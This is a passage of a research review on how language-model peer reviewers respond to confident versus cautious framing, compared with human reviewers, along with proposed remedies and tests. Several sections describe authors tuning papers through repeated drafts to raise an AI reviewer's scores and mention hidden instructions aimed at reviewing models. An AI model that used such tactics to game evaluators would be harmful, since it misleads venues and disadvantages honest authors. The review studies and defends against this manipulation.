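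Two other studies found related biases in reward models. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models favoured the higher score whether the answer was good or bad. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. The researchers reduced this bias with a probe built from the difference between a model's internal activity on text with and without expressed uncertainty. None of the peer-review studies attempted to intervene on the mechanism itself, but this intervention was tested on reward models, not reviewers.

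The ranking in *Relying on the Unreliable* resembles the results for research papers, where heavy hedging lowered scores and extra confidence raised them little or not at all. If models had simply learned that confident papers are better, boosters should have raised scores more, but the confident rewrites added too few boosters to rule out that explanation.

The claim that reviewing models learned to penalize hedges from reward models requires a further inference. A reward model shapes how a chat model writes, but that effect need not carry over to how it judges. A general penalty for caution also fits badly with Liao and colleagues' experiment, in which deleting specific qualifications lowered scores. Some openly available models come in versions from before and after training with a reward model. If both versions could follow a review form, a researcher could have them review the same confident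 and cautious papers and check whether the score gap between confident and cautious papers is larger after that training.

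## Whether human reviewers are moved less

The most direct test of whether framing sways people less than it sways models would be to give both conference reviewers and models the confident and cautious versions of the same papers, then compare how much each group's scores differ between versions. There seems to be no such experiment for full research papers. In several of the rewriting studies, people compared two versions, but only to check that the content had not changed. Li and colleagues assume in their abstract-rewriting study that the new wording would not sway people.

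The closest test used medical abstracts.

### Spun abstracts of cancer trials

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment sound more beneficial than the trial showed. In 2014 Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published an experiment with 30 abstracts of randomised cancer trials. None of the trials had found a statistically significant benefit on its primary outcomes, but all the abstracts overstated the treatment's benefit. Boutron's team edited each abstract by hand to remove the spin, kept it within 25 words of its original length, and replaced drug names with labels such as "treatment A". Clinicians and cancer researchers then answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10, including whether the treatment would benefit patients and how rigorous the study was.

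Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave the same abstracts and questions to 22 language models. The human experts had rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial when the abstract was spun. The models' ratings rose by 3.38 points on average, nearly five times as much. Every model's ratings shifted more than the experts' did, including those of models that were good at recognising spin when asked about it directly.

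The experts also rated the spun trials as less rigorous and less important than the neutral versions, though they thought better of the treatment and were more interested in reading the full article. They seem to have noticed a problem with the report and still overrated the drug. The models' ratings of rigour and importance also moved less than their ratings of benefit, but generally still more than the experts' did. Peer review is closer to judging rigour and importance than to judging whether a drug works, so the fivefold difference may not apply to review scores.

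The two versions also differ in more than framing. In one pair, the spun abstract concludes that a breast cancer drug was "at least as effective" as its rival, while the neutral one concludes that it was "not more effective". Both give the same main result, but in the neutral version Boutron's team added death rates and a second outcome that showed no advantage. Another pair concerns a test for precancerous changes. The spun version reports detection rates of 14.4% and 11.4% among women with mildly abnormal results, with a p-value of 0.035. The neutral version reports 21.8% and 19.9%, apparently for all the women, with a p-value of 0.143. GPT-4o mini rated the benefit at 7 for the spun version and 3 for the neutral one. A reader who has only the abstract sees different evidence in each version, so part of that drop is sensible.

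That problem affects people and models alike, so it doesn't explain why the models' scores shifted more, but it does mean that neither 0.71 nor 3.38 measures the effect of wording alone. The size of the models' shift also depends on who edits the abstracts. When Yun and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the spin from 150 abstracts in other medical fields, the models' average gap was 1.99 points. That set had no human ratings.

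The experiment also used old models. The most capable were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and many of the others were small. A current model might do much better, so the experiment is stronger evidence about 2024 models than about those that review papers now.

Hedging also swayed GPT-4o much more than it swayed people in the test of short factual answers described earlier. But *Relying on the Unreliable* reported that people tend to prefer unhedged answers from chatbots when they have no reference answer to check against. Reviewers of a new paper have no reference answer either.

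### Native-like and non-native English

People may be more easily swayed than models by the quality of the English. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had expected native-like English to raise the models' ratings, partly because of earlier research on human reviewers. In one study they summarise, a controlled experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020), readers gave the same scientific content lower ratings when the English was less native-like. The evidence was preliminary, and it covered only abstracts because the researchers edited the texts by hand.

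The other cited studies offer less direct evidence. Saposnik and colleagues (2014) found that submissions to the journal *Stroke* from non-English-speaking countries received lower priority scores and were less likely to be accepted, even after adjusting for other differences. Reviewers and editors may have been reacting to the language, but also to the country, the institution or the topic. Sayegh and colleagues (2024) found a modest association between writing style and recommendations in a simulated review.

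People plausibly care more about the quality of the English than models do, because a much larger share of their criticism concerned clarity in the 12-model benchmark by Li and colleagues. The two language experiments are hard to compare, though, since the models read whole papers in grammatical English and the people read abstracts. If both results hold, a conference that replaced some human reviewers with models would treat non-native writers more fairly and cautious writers less fairly.

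### Which version readers prefer

People often like scientific prose that a language model has edited. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers chose among a human-written abstract, a model-edited version, and a model-generated one. They picked the edited version 45% of the time and each of the others 27% to 28% of the time. Readers praised the edited abstracts as clearer, and some complained that the human-written ones gave no figures to support their conclusions.

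Human judgement is evidently open to arbitrary influences too, since the order of presentation affected readers' choices nearly as much as the editing did. Readers picked the abstract they saw first only 22% of the time, when chance would give about a third. That is 11 percentage points below chance, while the edited version was picked 12 points above it.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports a similar preference for texts that a model had improved, mostly because raters found them clearer and more exciting. Raters still preferred the original for a substantial share of the texts, and often had no clear preference. Conferences endorse favoring clearer text, but excitement is closer to framing, and a reviewer who finds a paper more exciting may well score its significance higher.

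Hazra (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, studied something closer to a reviewing decision. Researchers had an incentive to edit abstracts to the standard of a peer-reviewed venue. Careful stylistic edits improved an abstract's chance of acceptance, especially when a model had written the abstract and the researcher knew it. Style therefore influences human decisions, but this isn't necessarily a bias, because the edits were meant to make the abstracts better.

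Studies that show readers two versions side by side can make the effect on reviewers look larger than it is, because reviewers see only one version. A reader comparing both notices small differences and can consistently prefer one, yet might give both the same score if they arrived a month apart.

When people compared complete papers, they did not share the models' preference for machine-written ones. In the *LLM-REVal* simulation, Li and colleagues had people judge the 15 pairs of human-written and machine-written papers whose model scores differed most. People judged the human-written paper superior in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one in 33.3%. Those percentages are consistent with 17 and 10 out of 30 judgements, and a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if people had no preference. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer human-written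 papers, only that they disagreed with the models on the pairs where the models' preferences were strongest. Since the papers in each pair also differed in content, people may have been judging the science rather than the style.

### Forceful abstracts and real ratings

Real conference reviews provide much larger samples, but nobody controls the framing. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) developed a measure of how forcefully an abstract presents its results and applied it to 8,485 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025.

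A word count would not do, because authors with strong results have good reason to use strong words. For each paper, Qiu and colleagues therefore had a model extract the methods and results and write 30 new abstracts from them, in styles ranging from very cautious to visionary. GPT-4o then compared the real abstract with each of the 30 and picked the one with the stronger claims. If π is the strength of the real abstract and πₖ the strength of style k, the chance that the real one wins is

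P = π / (π + πₖ).

The paper's rhetorical score is the strength, on a logarithmic scale, that best fits the 30 outcomes. Because all the abstracts describe the same results, the score should mainly reflect framing. People with computer-science degrees agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 88.4% of the comparisons they checked.

The rhetorical scores were almost unrelated to the average ratings from the papers' reviewers, with a rank correlation of −0.015 (95% interval roughly −0.04 to +0.01). But they did predict citations. Among papers with similar ratings, subfields and years, each extra unit of rhetorical score went with about 24 more citations, compared with about 89 for an extra point in the average rating. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because reviewers read the whole paper, while many later readers see little more than the abstract.

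This is the best evidence that human reviewers resist strong rhetoric, but it has an important weakness. Authors with weaker papers may oversell more. If so, reviewers could reward forceful writing and the correlation would still be near zero, because the lower quality of those papers would offset the reward. Some of the later reviews were also partly or wholly machine-written.

Besides examining novelty claims, Kousha and Thelwall found that in many fields, length and linguistic complexity were more closely associated with ChatGPT's scores than with those of UK experts, according to Macharla Vasu and colleagues.

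These comparisons are weak evidence that experts are less influenced by style. The novelty comparison used departmental averages in place of expert scores. Those averages hide the differences between articles within a department, so style would appear to matter less to the experts even if they were just as susceptible. The comparison of length and complexity has the same problem if it used such averages too. The experts could also read the full articles.

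### Noticing that the research is invented

Human reviewers might be less easily swayed because they pay more attention to the research behind the words. In *Evaluating science*, Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues (2024) tested this at a conference on decision-making by mixing real submissions with 20 abstracts that ChatGPT had written about studies that never took place. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 217 human reviewers rated the quality of the invented research 2.79 points lower than that of the real research. GPT-4's ratings differed by 0.12 points, which was not significant.

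This experiment varied the content, not the framing, and shows that a fluent abstract without a study behind it could satisfy GPT-4 in 2023 but usually not specialists. The specialists had the advantage of knowing that one of their four abstracts would be machine-written, and they had to estimate how likely each was to be the fake. Suspecting an abstract gave them a reason to rate its research lower, whatever they thought of the design. GPT-4 made the same estimates but was poor at telling the fakes from the real submissions.

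### Human and model effects on one scale

A shift of 0.7 points can be large on one scale and small on another. One remedy is to divide each shift by the standard deviation of the ratings across papers. The averages that Li and colleagues published in the rhetoric study imply that, under the ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 gave 12 of the 120 original papers a 3, 48 a 5, 55 a 6 and 5 an 8. The mean is 5.38, so the standard deviation is

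√[(12 × 2.38² + 48 × 0.38² + 55 × 0.62² + 5 × 2.62²) / 120] ≈ 1.04 points.

GPT-5.5's ratings for bold and cautious novelty claims differed by 0.16 points, or

0.16 / 1.04 ≈ 0.15 standard deviations.

Suppose that ratings follow a normal distribution and a conference accepts the top 27%, as ICLR did in 2026. The cut-off is then 0.61 standard deviations above the mean. An author who gains 0.15 standard deviations by rewriting needs a paper that would otherwise be rated only 0.46 above the mean, and 32% of papers meet that standard. This raises the author's chance of acceptance from 27% to 32%, provided that nobody else rewrites.

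The same calculation for GPT-5 mini and for the cancer experts gives:

| Rater and comparison | Shift in points | Standard deviation | Shift in standard deviations | Chance of acceptance, up from 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, bold or cautious novelty claims | 0.16 | 1.04 | 0.15 | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini, bold or cautious novelty claims | 0.71 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 54% |
| Cancer experts, spun or neutral abstract | 0.71 | 2 to 3 (assumed) | 0.24 to 0.36 | 35% to 40% |

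The spread of the experts' ratings is a guess. Ratings of real abstracts in Shcherbiak and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of 1.8 on a scale of the same length, and using that figure would put the experts' shift slightly above the range in the table.

The experts fall between the two models. This doesn't show that people are more easily swayed than GPT-5.5, because the experts judged a drug rather than a paper, and the acceptance figure in their row is only illustrative. Spin lowered their ratings on rigour, the question closest to peer review. Qiu and colleagues' data suggest almost no effect on human ratings. The true effect on human reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from zero to a third of a standard deviation. The two models differ by more than that range, so comparing a human panel with a particular model may be more useful than comparing humans with models in general.

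The figures for the models are also rough. Their standard deviations include random variation between reviews, which makes the share look smaller. The 120 papers cover the range of quality fairly evenly, so they are probably more spread out than a normal batch of submissions, which has the same effect. Models generally bunch their ratings together. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with the human reviewers of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions and found that the models used a narrower part of the scale. Half a point therefore moves a paper past more competitors in a model's ranking than in a human one.

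Measured decisions would be better than estimated ones. The rhetoric study measured them for models and found a gap of 12 percentage points in the share of accepts between bold and cautious novelty claims, but none of the human studies described here reports a comparable count for two framings of the same paper.

The comparison between models and people remains weak, mainly because the experiments differed in almost every way. Researchers gave models full machine-learning papers with subtle changes throughout and asked for a conference rating. They gave people short abstracts, often in medicine, with larger changes, and asked about a drug's benefit or which text they preferred. Any of these differences could explain a gap between the results.

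A direct experiment would need many reviews because single human ratings are so noisy. To detect a shift of d standard deviations with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% threshold, an experimenter needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

reviews of each version. For a shift as small as GPT-5.5's, that is about 700 reviews of each version. For one as large as GPT-5 mini's, 32 would be enough. ICLR 2026 collected 75,800 reviews, so a large conference could easily run the experiment with volunteers, and even a small one could find out whether its reviewers are as susceptible as the worst models.

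### Whether human errors cancel out

Even if framing affects people and models equally on average, a panel of people might still be safer than a panel of models. People's mistakes differ, so they partly cancel when a conference averages the ratings, but models may all make the same mistakes.

AI reviewers agree with each other more than with human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between scores from different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Human reviewers of the same paper also agree only weakly. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) cite correlations of 0.14 and 0.18 for ICLR and report 0.31 in their own sample of 984 papers on language processing.

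Agreement is not in itself a fault, since accurate reviewers would agree too. We can estimate how much of the models' agreement reflects something that people also see. If all these figures describe single ratings, the correlation between what the models have in common and what the human reviewers have in common is about

0.15 / √(0.49 × 0.14) ≈ 0.57.

Squaring that correlation gives about 0.33, so only about a third of the variation in the models' shared opinion corresponds to the human consensus. The rest could be shared error, or qualities that the models detect and people miss. The estimate is very uncertain because Baumann and colleagues' simulation used only 60 papers, which gives the correlation a standard error of about 0.13.

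For framing, it matters which part of the response is shared. Suppose that a bolder version of a paper raises reviewer i's rating by

m + uᵢ,

where m is the average response of all reviewers of that kind and uᵢ is the personal part, which may be positive or negative. If the personal parts have a standard deviation σ and any two of them a correlation ρ, the average rating from n reviewers rises by m, give or take a standard deviation of

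σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding reviewers shrinks the personal part, especially when ρ is small, but doesn't change m. All six of Macharla Vasu and colleagues' models preferred confident wording on average, and all five models in the rhetoric study preferred bold novelty claims, so a panel of different models would keep that bias. A human panel would also keep its own m. The cancer experts' ratings rose by 0.71 points on average, and averaging would not have removed that increase. So we can't conclude from the independence argument that framing biases people less. Whether it does depends on the size of m for human reviewers, which nobody has measured for full papers.

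Independence does protect against an author who tunes a paper to one reviewer. By testing many drafts on a model, the author finds wording that suits that model's personal quirks. Suppose this gains 0.5 points from the model, half as much from other models, and nothing from people. For a paper with four reviews, the average rating then rises by:

| Reviewers | Rise in the average rating |
|---|---|
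| The same model four times | 0.50 |
| That model and three other models | 0.31 |
| That model and three people | 0.13 |

The assumption that half the gain carries over to other models is in line with Kaneko's results.

Because human reviewers judge papers independently, they are often inconsistent. In an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021, two committees judged the same papers separately. The second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted, as Hatzel and colleagues recount, and accepted roughly 15% of those that the first rejected. Even a small bias that every reviewer shares gives authors a reason to change how they write, but this kind of randomness does not, because it favours nobody in particular.

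Baumann and colleagues offer another argument for human panels. On 8,015 ICLR papers with both human and AI reviews, they tested how well each group's average ratings separated accepted papers from rejected ones. The human averages scored 0.822 and the AI averages 0.710, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They see this gap as a practical drawback of relying on reviewers that are all alike. That interpretation is doubtful because most reviews at the conference were not fully machine-written, so the human averages usually combined more ratings, which alone would make them less noisy. The area chairs had also read the reviews before deciding, and may have given more weight to the human ones. A fairer test would compare equal numbers of human and AI ratings with something neither had influenced, such as whether other researchers could later reproduce the results.

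## Which reviewers are affected, and what reduces the effect

A conference that uses machine scores will rely on one version of one model, or a few. The main rewriting experiments cover only some of the candidates:

| Study | What changed | Models that gave scores | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko | Abstract | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2024–25 |
| Chen and colleagues | Abstract | GPT-4o mini, Qwen3, five specialised systems | 2024–25 |
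| Wang and colleagues | Key claims | Gemini 2.5, GPT 5.1 | 2025 |
| Yang and colleagues | Most of the text | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 mini | 2025 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Whole paper | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025–26 |
| Li and colleagues (abstracts) | Abstract | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4, GPT 5.4 Mini | 2025–26 |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Confidence throughout | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemma 3, Qwen3 VL, GLM 4.7 | 2025–26 |
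| Li and colleagues (rhetoric) | Six kinds of framing | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 | 2025–26 |
| Liao and colleagues | Qualifications in single paragraphs | Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 |
| Guo | Stated limitations deleted | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 |

All ten models in the confidence experiment and the rhetoric study scored confident or bold wording above cautious wording on average. But how susceptible a model looks depends on the test. Of the five models in the rhetoric study, GPT-5 mini had the widest gap between its scores for bold and cautious novelty claims. Yet of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested, its scores rose the least, by 0.91 points compared with 1.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.47 for Claude Sonnet 4. It also gave the original papers the highest scores of the three, so its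 scores had less room to rise.

There seems to be no published framing test of Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini 4 model. The only related test of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 is Guo's deletion test, which did not vary how confident the prose was. One reason is that researchers avoid models whose training data may include the papers' decisions, and these are usually the newest models. Using submissions still under review avoids this problem, but Guo found a matching public preprint for only 29% of the ICLR 2027 submissions tried.

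### New versions of the same model

Results for an older model may not hold for a newer version, which can score the same papers very differently. Guo had twenty models review the same 24 ICLR 2027 submissions on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 are accepts. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, gave accept scores 82% of the time. The share was 46% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Opus 4.8, 17% for Opus 5 and 12% for Opus 5.5, which came out in September. Google's models went from 79% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Human reviewers gave accept scores 31% of the time.

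Chance does not explain the drop. When Guo reran the two Opus versions on the same papers, only one paper per version crossed the acceptance threshold. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. Opus 5.5 rejected 95 papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted and accepted none that Opus 4.6 had rejected.

The two versions still ranked papers in a similar order. On 57 papers, the percentile estimates of Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.9 for two runs of a single version. The newer version therefore reordered some papers, but mostly it was harsher.

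A harsher reviewer isn't necessarily less sensitive to framing. Suppose that underlying scores follow a normal distribution and that confident wording raises each score by 0.3 standard deviations. A reviewer that accepts 82% of papers with ordinary wording would accept 89% with confident wording, and one that accepts 12% would accept 19%. Both acceptance rates rise by 7 percentage points. But more than a third of the papers the harsh reviewer accepts (7 of 19) would have been rejected with ordinary wording, compared with about one in 13 for the lenient reviewer.

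A reviewer can also look robust to framing because its scores hardly vary. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each rated 23 of Guo's 24 papers a 2, so a framing test that recorded only the rating would probably find almost no effect. That would not show good judgement, since GPT-6.1 Sol also gave a 1 or 2 to 16 of 20 award-winning papers that it did not recognise. Percentiles can be more informative than ratings. GPT-6 Astra's ratings separated accepted from rejected ICLR 2026 papers no better than guessing (0.51, where 0.5 is chance), while its percentiles reached 0.72. A framing test on these models should therefore record percentiles and confirm that the reviewer responds to quality.

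### Separating the critique from the verdict

A new version could be harsher because it finds more faults or because it judges the same faults more severely. To test which, Guo removed every score and every mention of acceptance from reviews written by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, then had each version rate both sets of reviews in new sessions without seeing the papers.

Across 79 papers, the accept share fell by 51 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5. Guo splits this change into parts that add up to the total:

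| Part | What it measures | Change in accept share |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Replacing the older version's critique with the newer one's | −35 |
| Scorer | Having the newer version rate the same critique | +14 |
| Verdict | Change in how much more favourable a version's full review is than its rating of its own critique | −30 |

Opus 4.6 gave more generous verdicts than its critiques supported. It accepted 65% of the papers in its full reviews but 28% when it rated its own critiques, a difference of 37 points. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 14% and 7%, a difference of 7 points.

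Opus 5.5's critiques also contained more objections, with a median of 27 weaknesses per paper compared with 12 for Opus 4.6, counted after GPT-6 Astra had rewritten all the critiques in a fixed neutral format. On a sample of 30 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol judged that the text supported 83% of the weaknesses listed by Opus 5.5 and 87% of those listed by Opus 4.6. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the scorer, the neutral rewriting, which removed the evaluative words, reduced the effect of the critique from 35 points to 24. The tone of the critiques may therefore account for some of the effect, but most of it remained.

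The results depend on what the scorer is given. On 22 of these papers, Opus 5.5 was 17 points more lenient than the other scorer when it was given only the critiques, but 14 points stricter when it was also given the papers.

Researchers could use the same method to test whether framing changes the critique or affects the score directly, though none of the framing studies tried this. They would collect critiques of the confident and cautious versions of each paper, remove the scores, and have one model rate the critiques alone. If the gap between versions remained, the framing would have changed what the reviewer wrote. If the gap vanished, the framing would have affected the score directly, and a conference could reduce the effect by having a model that never sees the paper assign the scores.

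### Changing the instructions

In the rhetoric study, strict instructions lowered ratings but did not make reviewers less sensitive to framing. Guo's results suggest that instructions do not reliably control even severity. When the prompt said that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked for a 3 or 4 for roughly the top 30%, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

Instructions can bring scores closer to human ones while barely changing how the papers rank. Guo reports that Qin and colleagues (2026) added guidance for area chairs to the prompt, and the average distance from human scores fell from 1.46 to 0.20 points. The rank correlation with human scores rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. Framing benefits authors by raising their paper's rank, so this kind of calibration is unlikely to reduce the benefit.

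Switching to another conference's review form offers little protection either. Yang and colleagues took papers that their system had revised using ICLR's review form and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review them under other conferences' guidelines. The revisions raised scores by 1.20 points on ICLR's scale from 1 to 10 (13% of the scale's range), compared with 0.60 for NeurIPS (12%) and 0.53 for ICML (11%), both on scales from 1 to 6.

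### Repeated reviews and several models

Averaging several reviews of a paper by the same model reduces random error but leaves a shared bias in place. If confident wording adds m points and a single review has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages of n reviews of each version has

mean m and standard deviation σ√(2/n).

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the confidence experiment of Macharla Vasu and colleagues gives m = 0.41 and σ = 0.49. Assuming normal errors and the same effect on every paper:

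| Reviews of each version | Average gap | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that the confident version scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 88% |
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 99% |

Averaging several reviews reduces random variation in the scores, but it doesn't reduce the effect of framing. The confident version therefore wins more reliably as the number of reviews grows. This is consistent with the abstract-rewriting study, in which Li and colleagues found significant gains in averages of eight reviews. Averaging is still worthwhile because it makes fewer decisions depend on chance.

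A panel of different models would keep a shared preference too, but it might weaken revisions tuned to one of them. Yang and colleagues had each of their three models review papers that the system had revised using feedback from one, so we can work out what a panel of all three would have given:

| Model that guided the revisions | Gain from that model | Average gain from all three |
|---|---|---|
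| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The panel would have removed almost half of the score gain from papers tuned to Claude Sonnet 4. It would not have protected against papers tuned to Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Claude Sonnet 4 raised its scores for those revisions even more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two of the three models come from the same company, and a more varied panel might do better. But adding a model helps only if it is less susceptible than those already on the panel.

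### Ranking instead of rating

If versions differ mainly in harshness, a conference could ignore the ratings and accept the papers each version ranks highest. Guo tried this by accepting the top 30% of papers by each version's own percentiles. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their ratings. The two Gemini versions agreed on 50 of 60, compared with 27. Agreement with human reviewers did not clearly improve.

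This deals with changes in severity, but there is no reason to expect it to deal with framing, because a paper that gains points from confident wording also moves up the ranking at the expense of a more cautiously worded one. Guo's percentiles are also only estimates, which each model made after reading a single paper.

A further step is to have the model compare papers in pairs or place each among reference papers of known standing. Guo recommends these designs because a version change affects the order of papers less than it affects their ratings. Nobody seems to have tested how framing affects such comparisons. They could increase its effect, since a bold claim may stand out more next to a cautious one.

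### Asking for evidence

A reviewer might rely less on tone if it had to support each judgment with evidence from the paper. The strict instructions in the rhetoric study told the model to give evidence, but the model itself decided what counted as evidence. A second model could check the evidence instead, as GPT-6.1 Sol did when it compared Guo's lists of weaknesses with the papers. However, GPT-6.1 Sol checked only criticisms, and favourable framing also works by adding praise.

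The rule would also have to specify what kind of evidence counts. If a reviewer only had to quote the paper, it could quote the authors' own praise, such as the description of two datasets as complementary in Yang and colleagues' example. A better rule would require a result, such as a table showing that the method behaves differently on the two datasets.

The closest thing to a test of whether structured questions help involves TreeReview, a system that works through a tree of questions about the paper. Chen and colleagues suggest that this design may make it more robust. When they made the wording of abstracts more complex, TreeReview's scores for papers it had first rated below its average rose by only 0.13 points, compared with 0.73 for MARG, a system that divides the review among several agents. But TreeReview's scores for the higher-rated papers fell by 0.32 points. The two changes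 therefore differed by 0.45 points, almost the same as for Qwen3 (0.46), which reviews without any such structure. Much of this difference may be regression to the mean, so these results are poor evidence that the questions help.

### Putting papers into neutral wording

If the wording causes the problem, a conference could rewrite every submission in a uniform style before the model reads it. Kaneko reports that paraphrasing submissions partly counteracts abstracts tuned to a reviewer. This makes sense when the tuned wording happens to suit one model, because paraphrasing replaces that wording. But a faithful paraphrase of "may improve" still expresses doubt, so paraphrasing would probably not remove the penalty for caution. Deleting the hedges would remove the penalty, but it would also remove the doubt the authors meant to express.

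Kaneko also found that reviews of the tuned papers were less predictable to a language model, and suggests using this as a warning sign. This could help a conference choose which papers to examine more closely, but it would not correct their scores.

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), a study of how to manipulate language models that judge other models' answers, tested a stronger form of neutral rewriting. A helper model removed the stylistic elements from every answer before the judge saw it. The paper concludes that this can work in simple cases, such as the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval, but is inappropriate for paper reviewing.

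The rewriting model may change the science, in which case the conference would be judging authors on sentences they did not write. Rewriting can also change scores by itself, as it did with Gemini 3.5 Flash. This would matter less if every paper's score fell by the same amount, but nobody has shown that it would.

A researcher could test neutral rewording directly with little effort, because confident and cautious versions of hundreds of papers already exist. The test would have a model rewrite both versions of each paper in neutral wording, then measure how much the score gap shrinks. If it shrinks only slightly, the remedy doesn't work, regardless of its risks.

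### Testing before deployment

Macharla Vasu and colleagues propose that conferences test any reviewing model on pairs of rewrites before they use it. Baumann and colleagues want models to be deployed only if they resist manipulation, and want the tests to include ordinary rewriting as well as hidden instructions. They also ask organisers to publish the prompts and model versions so that others can repeat the tests. These proposals would help identify models that are sensitive to framing, but would not make those models less sensitive.

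A model may pass an easy test and fail a harder one. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of revising the same papers, with these average gains from Claude Sonnet 4:

| Method | Gain |
|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper after a review | +0.33 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract | +0.46 |
| Repeated revision with a fixed set of edits | +0.90 |
| Their own system, which chooses edits to suit the reviews | +1.53 |

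A conference that tried only the single rewrite might conclude that the model was fairly robust. Chen and colleagues similarly argue against relying on one fixed rewriting template. Comparing a fixed pair of versions shows whether the model prefers one kind of wording, while the harder tests, which search for the highest-scoring version, show how much a determined author could gain. Both matter, and the version the search selects should be given fresh reviews.

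The test papers also have to be new to the model. Yang and colleagues' automatic process for collecting unpublished preprints makes it easy to gather new papers as models change, but it keeps only middling ones, so a conference would need to add strong and weak papers.

### What a venue could measure

The test should use the same set-up that the conference plans to deploy. When Guo replaced the built-in instructions of the software that runs Claude with a single line, Opus 4.6's accept share fell from 82% to 57%, while Opus 5.5's ratings did not change. Changing the model version, prompt or software is therefore a reason to repeat the test.

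The basic measurement is the average score gap between confident and cautious versions of the conference's own submissions, used with the authors' permission. If the model reviews each version once, the earlier sample-size formula for human reviewers applies, with d equal to the gap divided by the model's run-to-run standard deviation σ. To detect a gap of 0.2 points, the organisers need about 94 papers if the model's scores vary as little as Claude Sonnet 4.6's (σ = 0.49), and about 600 if they vary as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash's (σ = 1.24). Both numbers would be somewhat higher if wording affects some papers' scores more than others. Li and colleagues spent about $5 on each rewrite in the rhetoric study, so two versions of 94 papers would cost less than $1,000, excluding the reviews.

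The organisers could have the model review the same unedited papers twice to see how many decisions change by chance at their own threshold. Specialists should check some of the rewrites against the experiments. The organisers should also compare the model's scores with human ratings of the same papers, because a model whose scores don't change with framing may not respond to differences in quality either.

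If area chairs will see the scores, their reactions need testing too. In a trial that doesn't affect real decisions, the organisers could show some area chairs the score for a paper's confident version and others the score for its cautious version, then count how often their recommendations differ.
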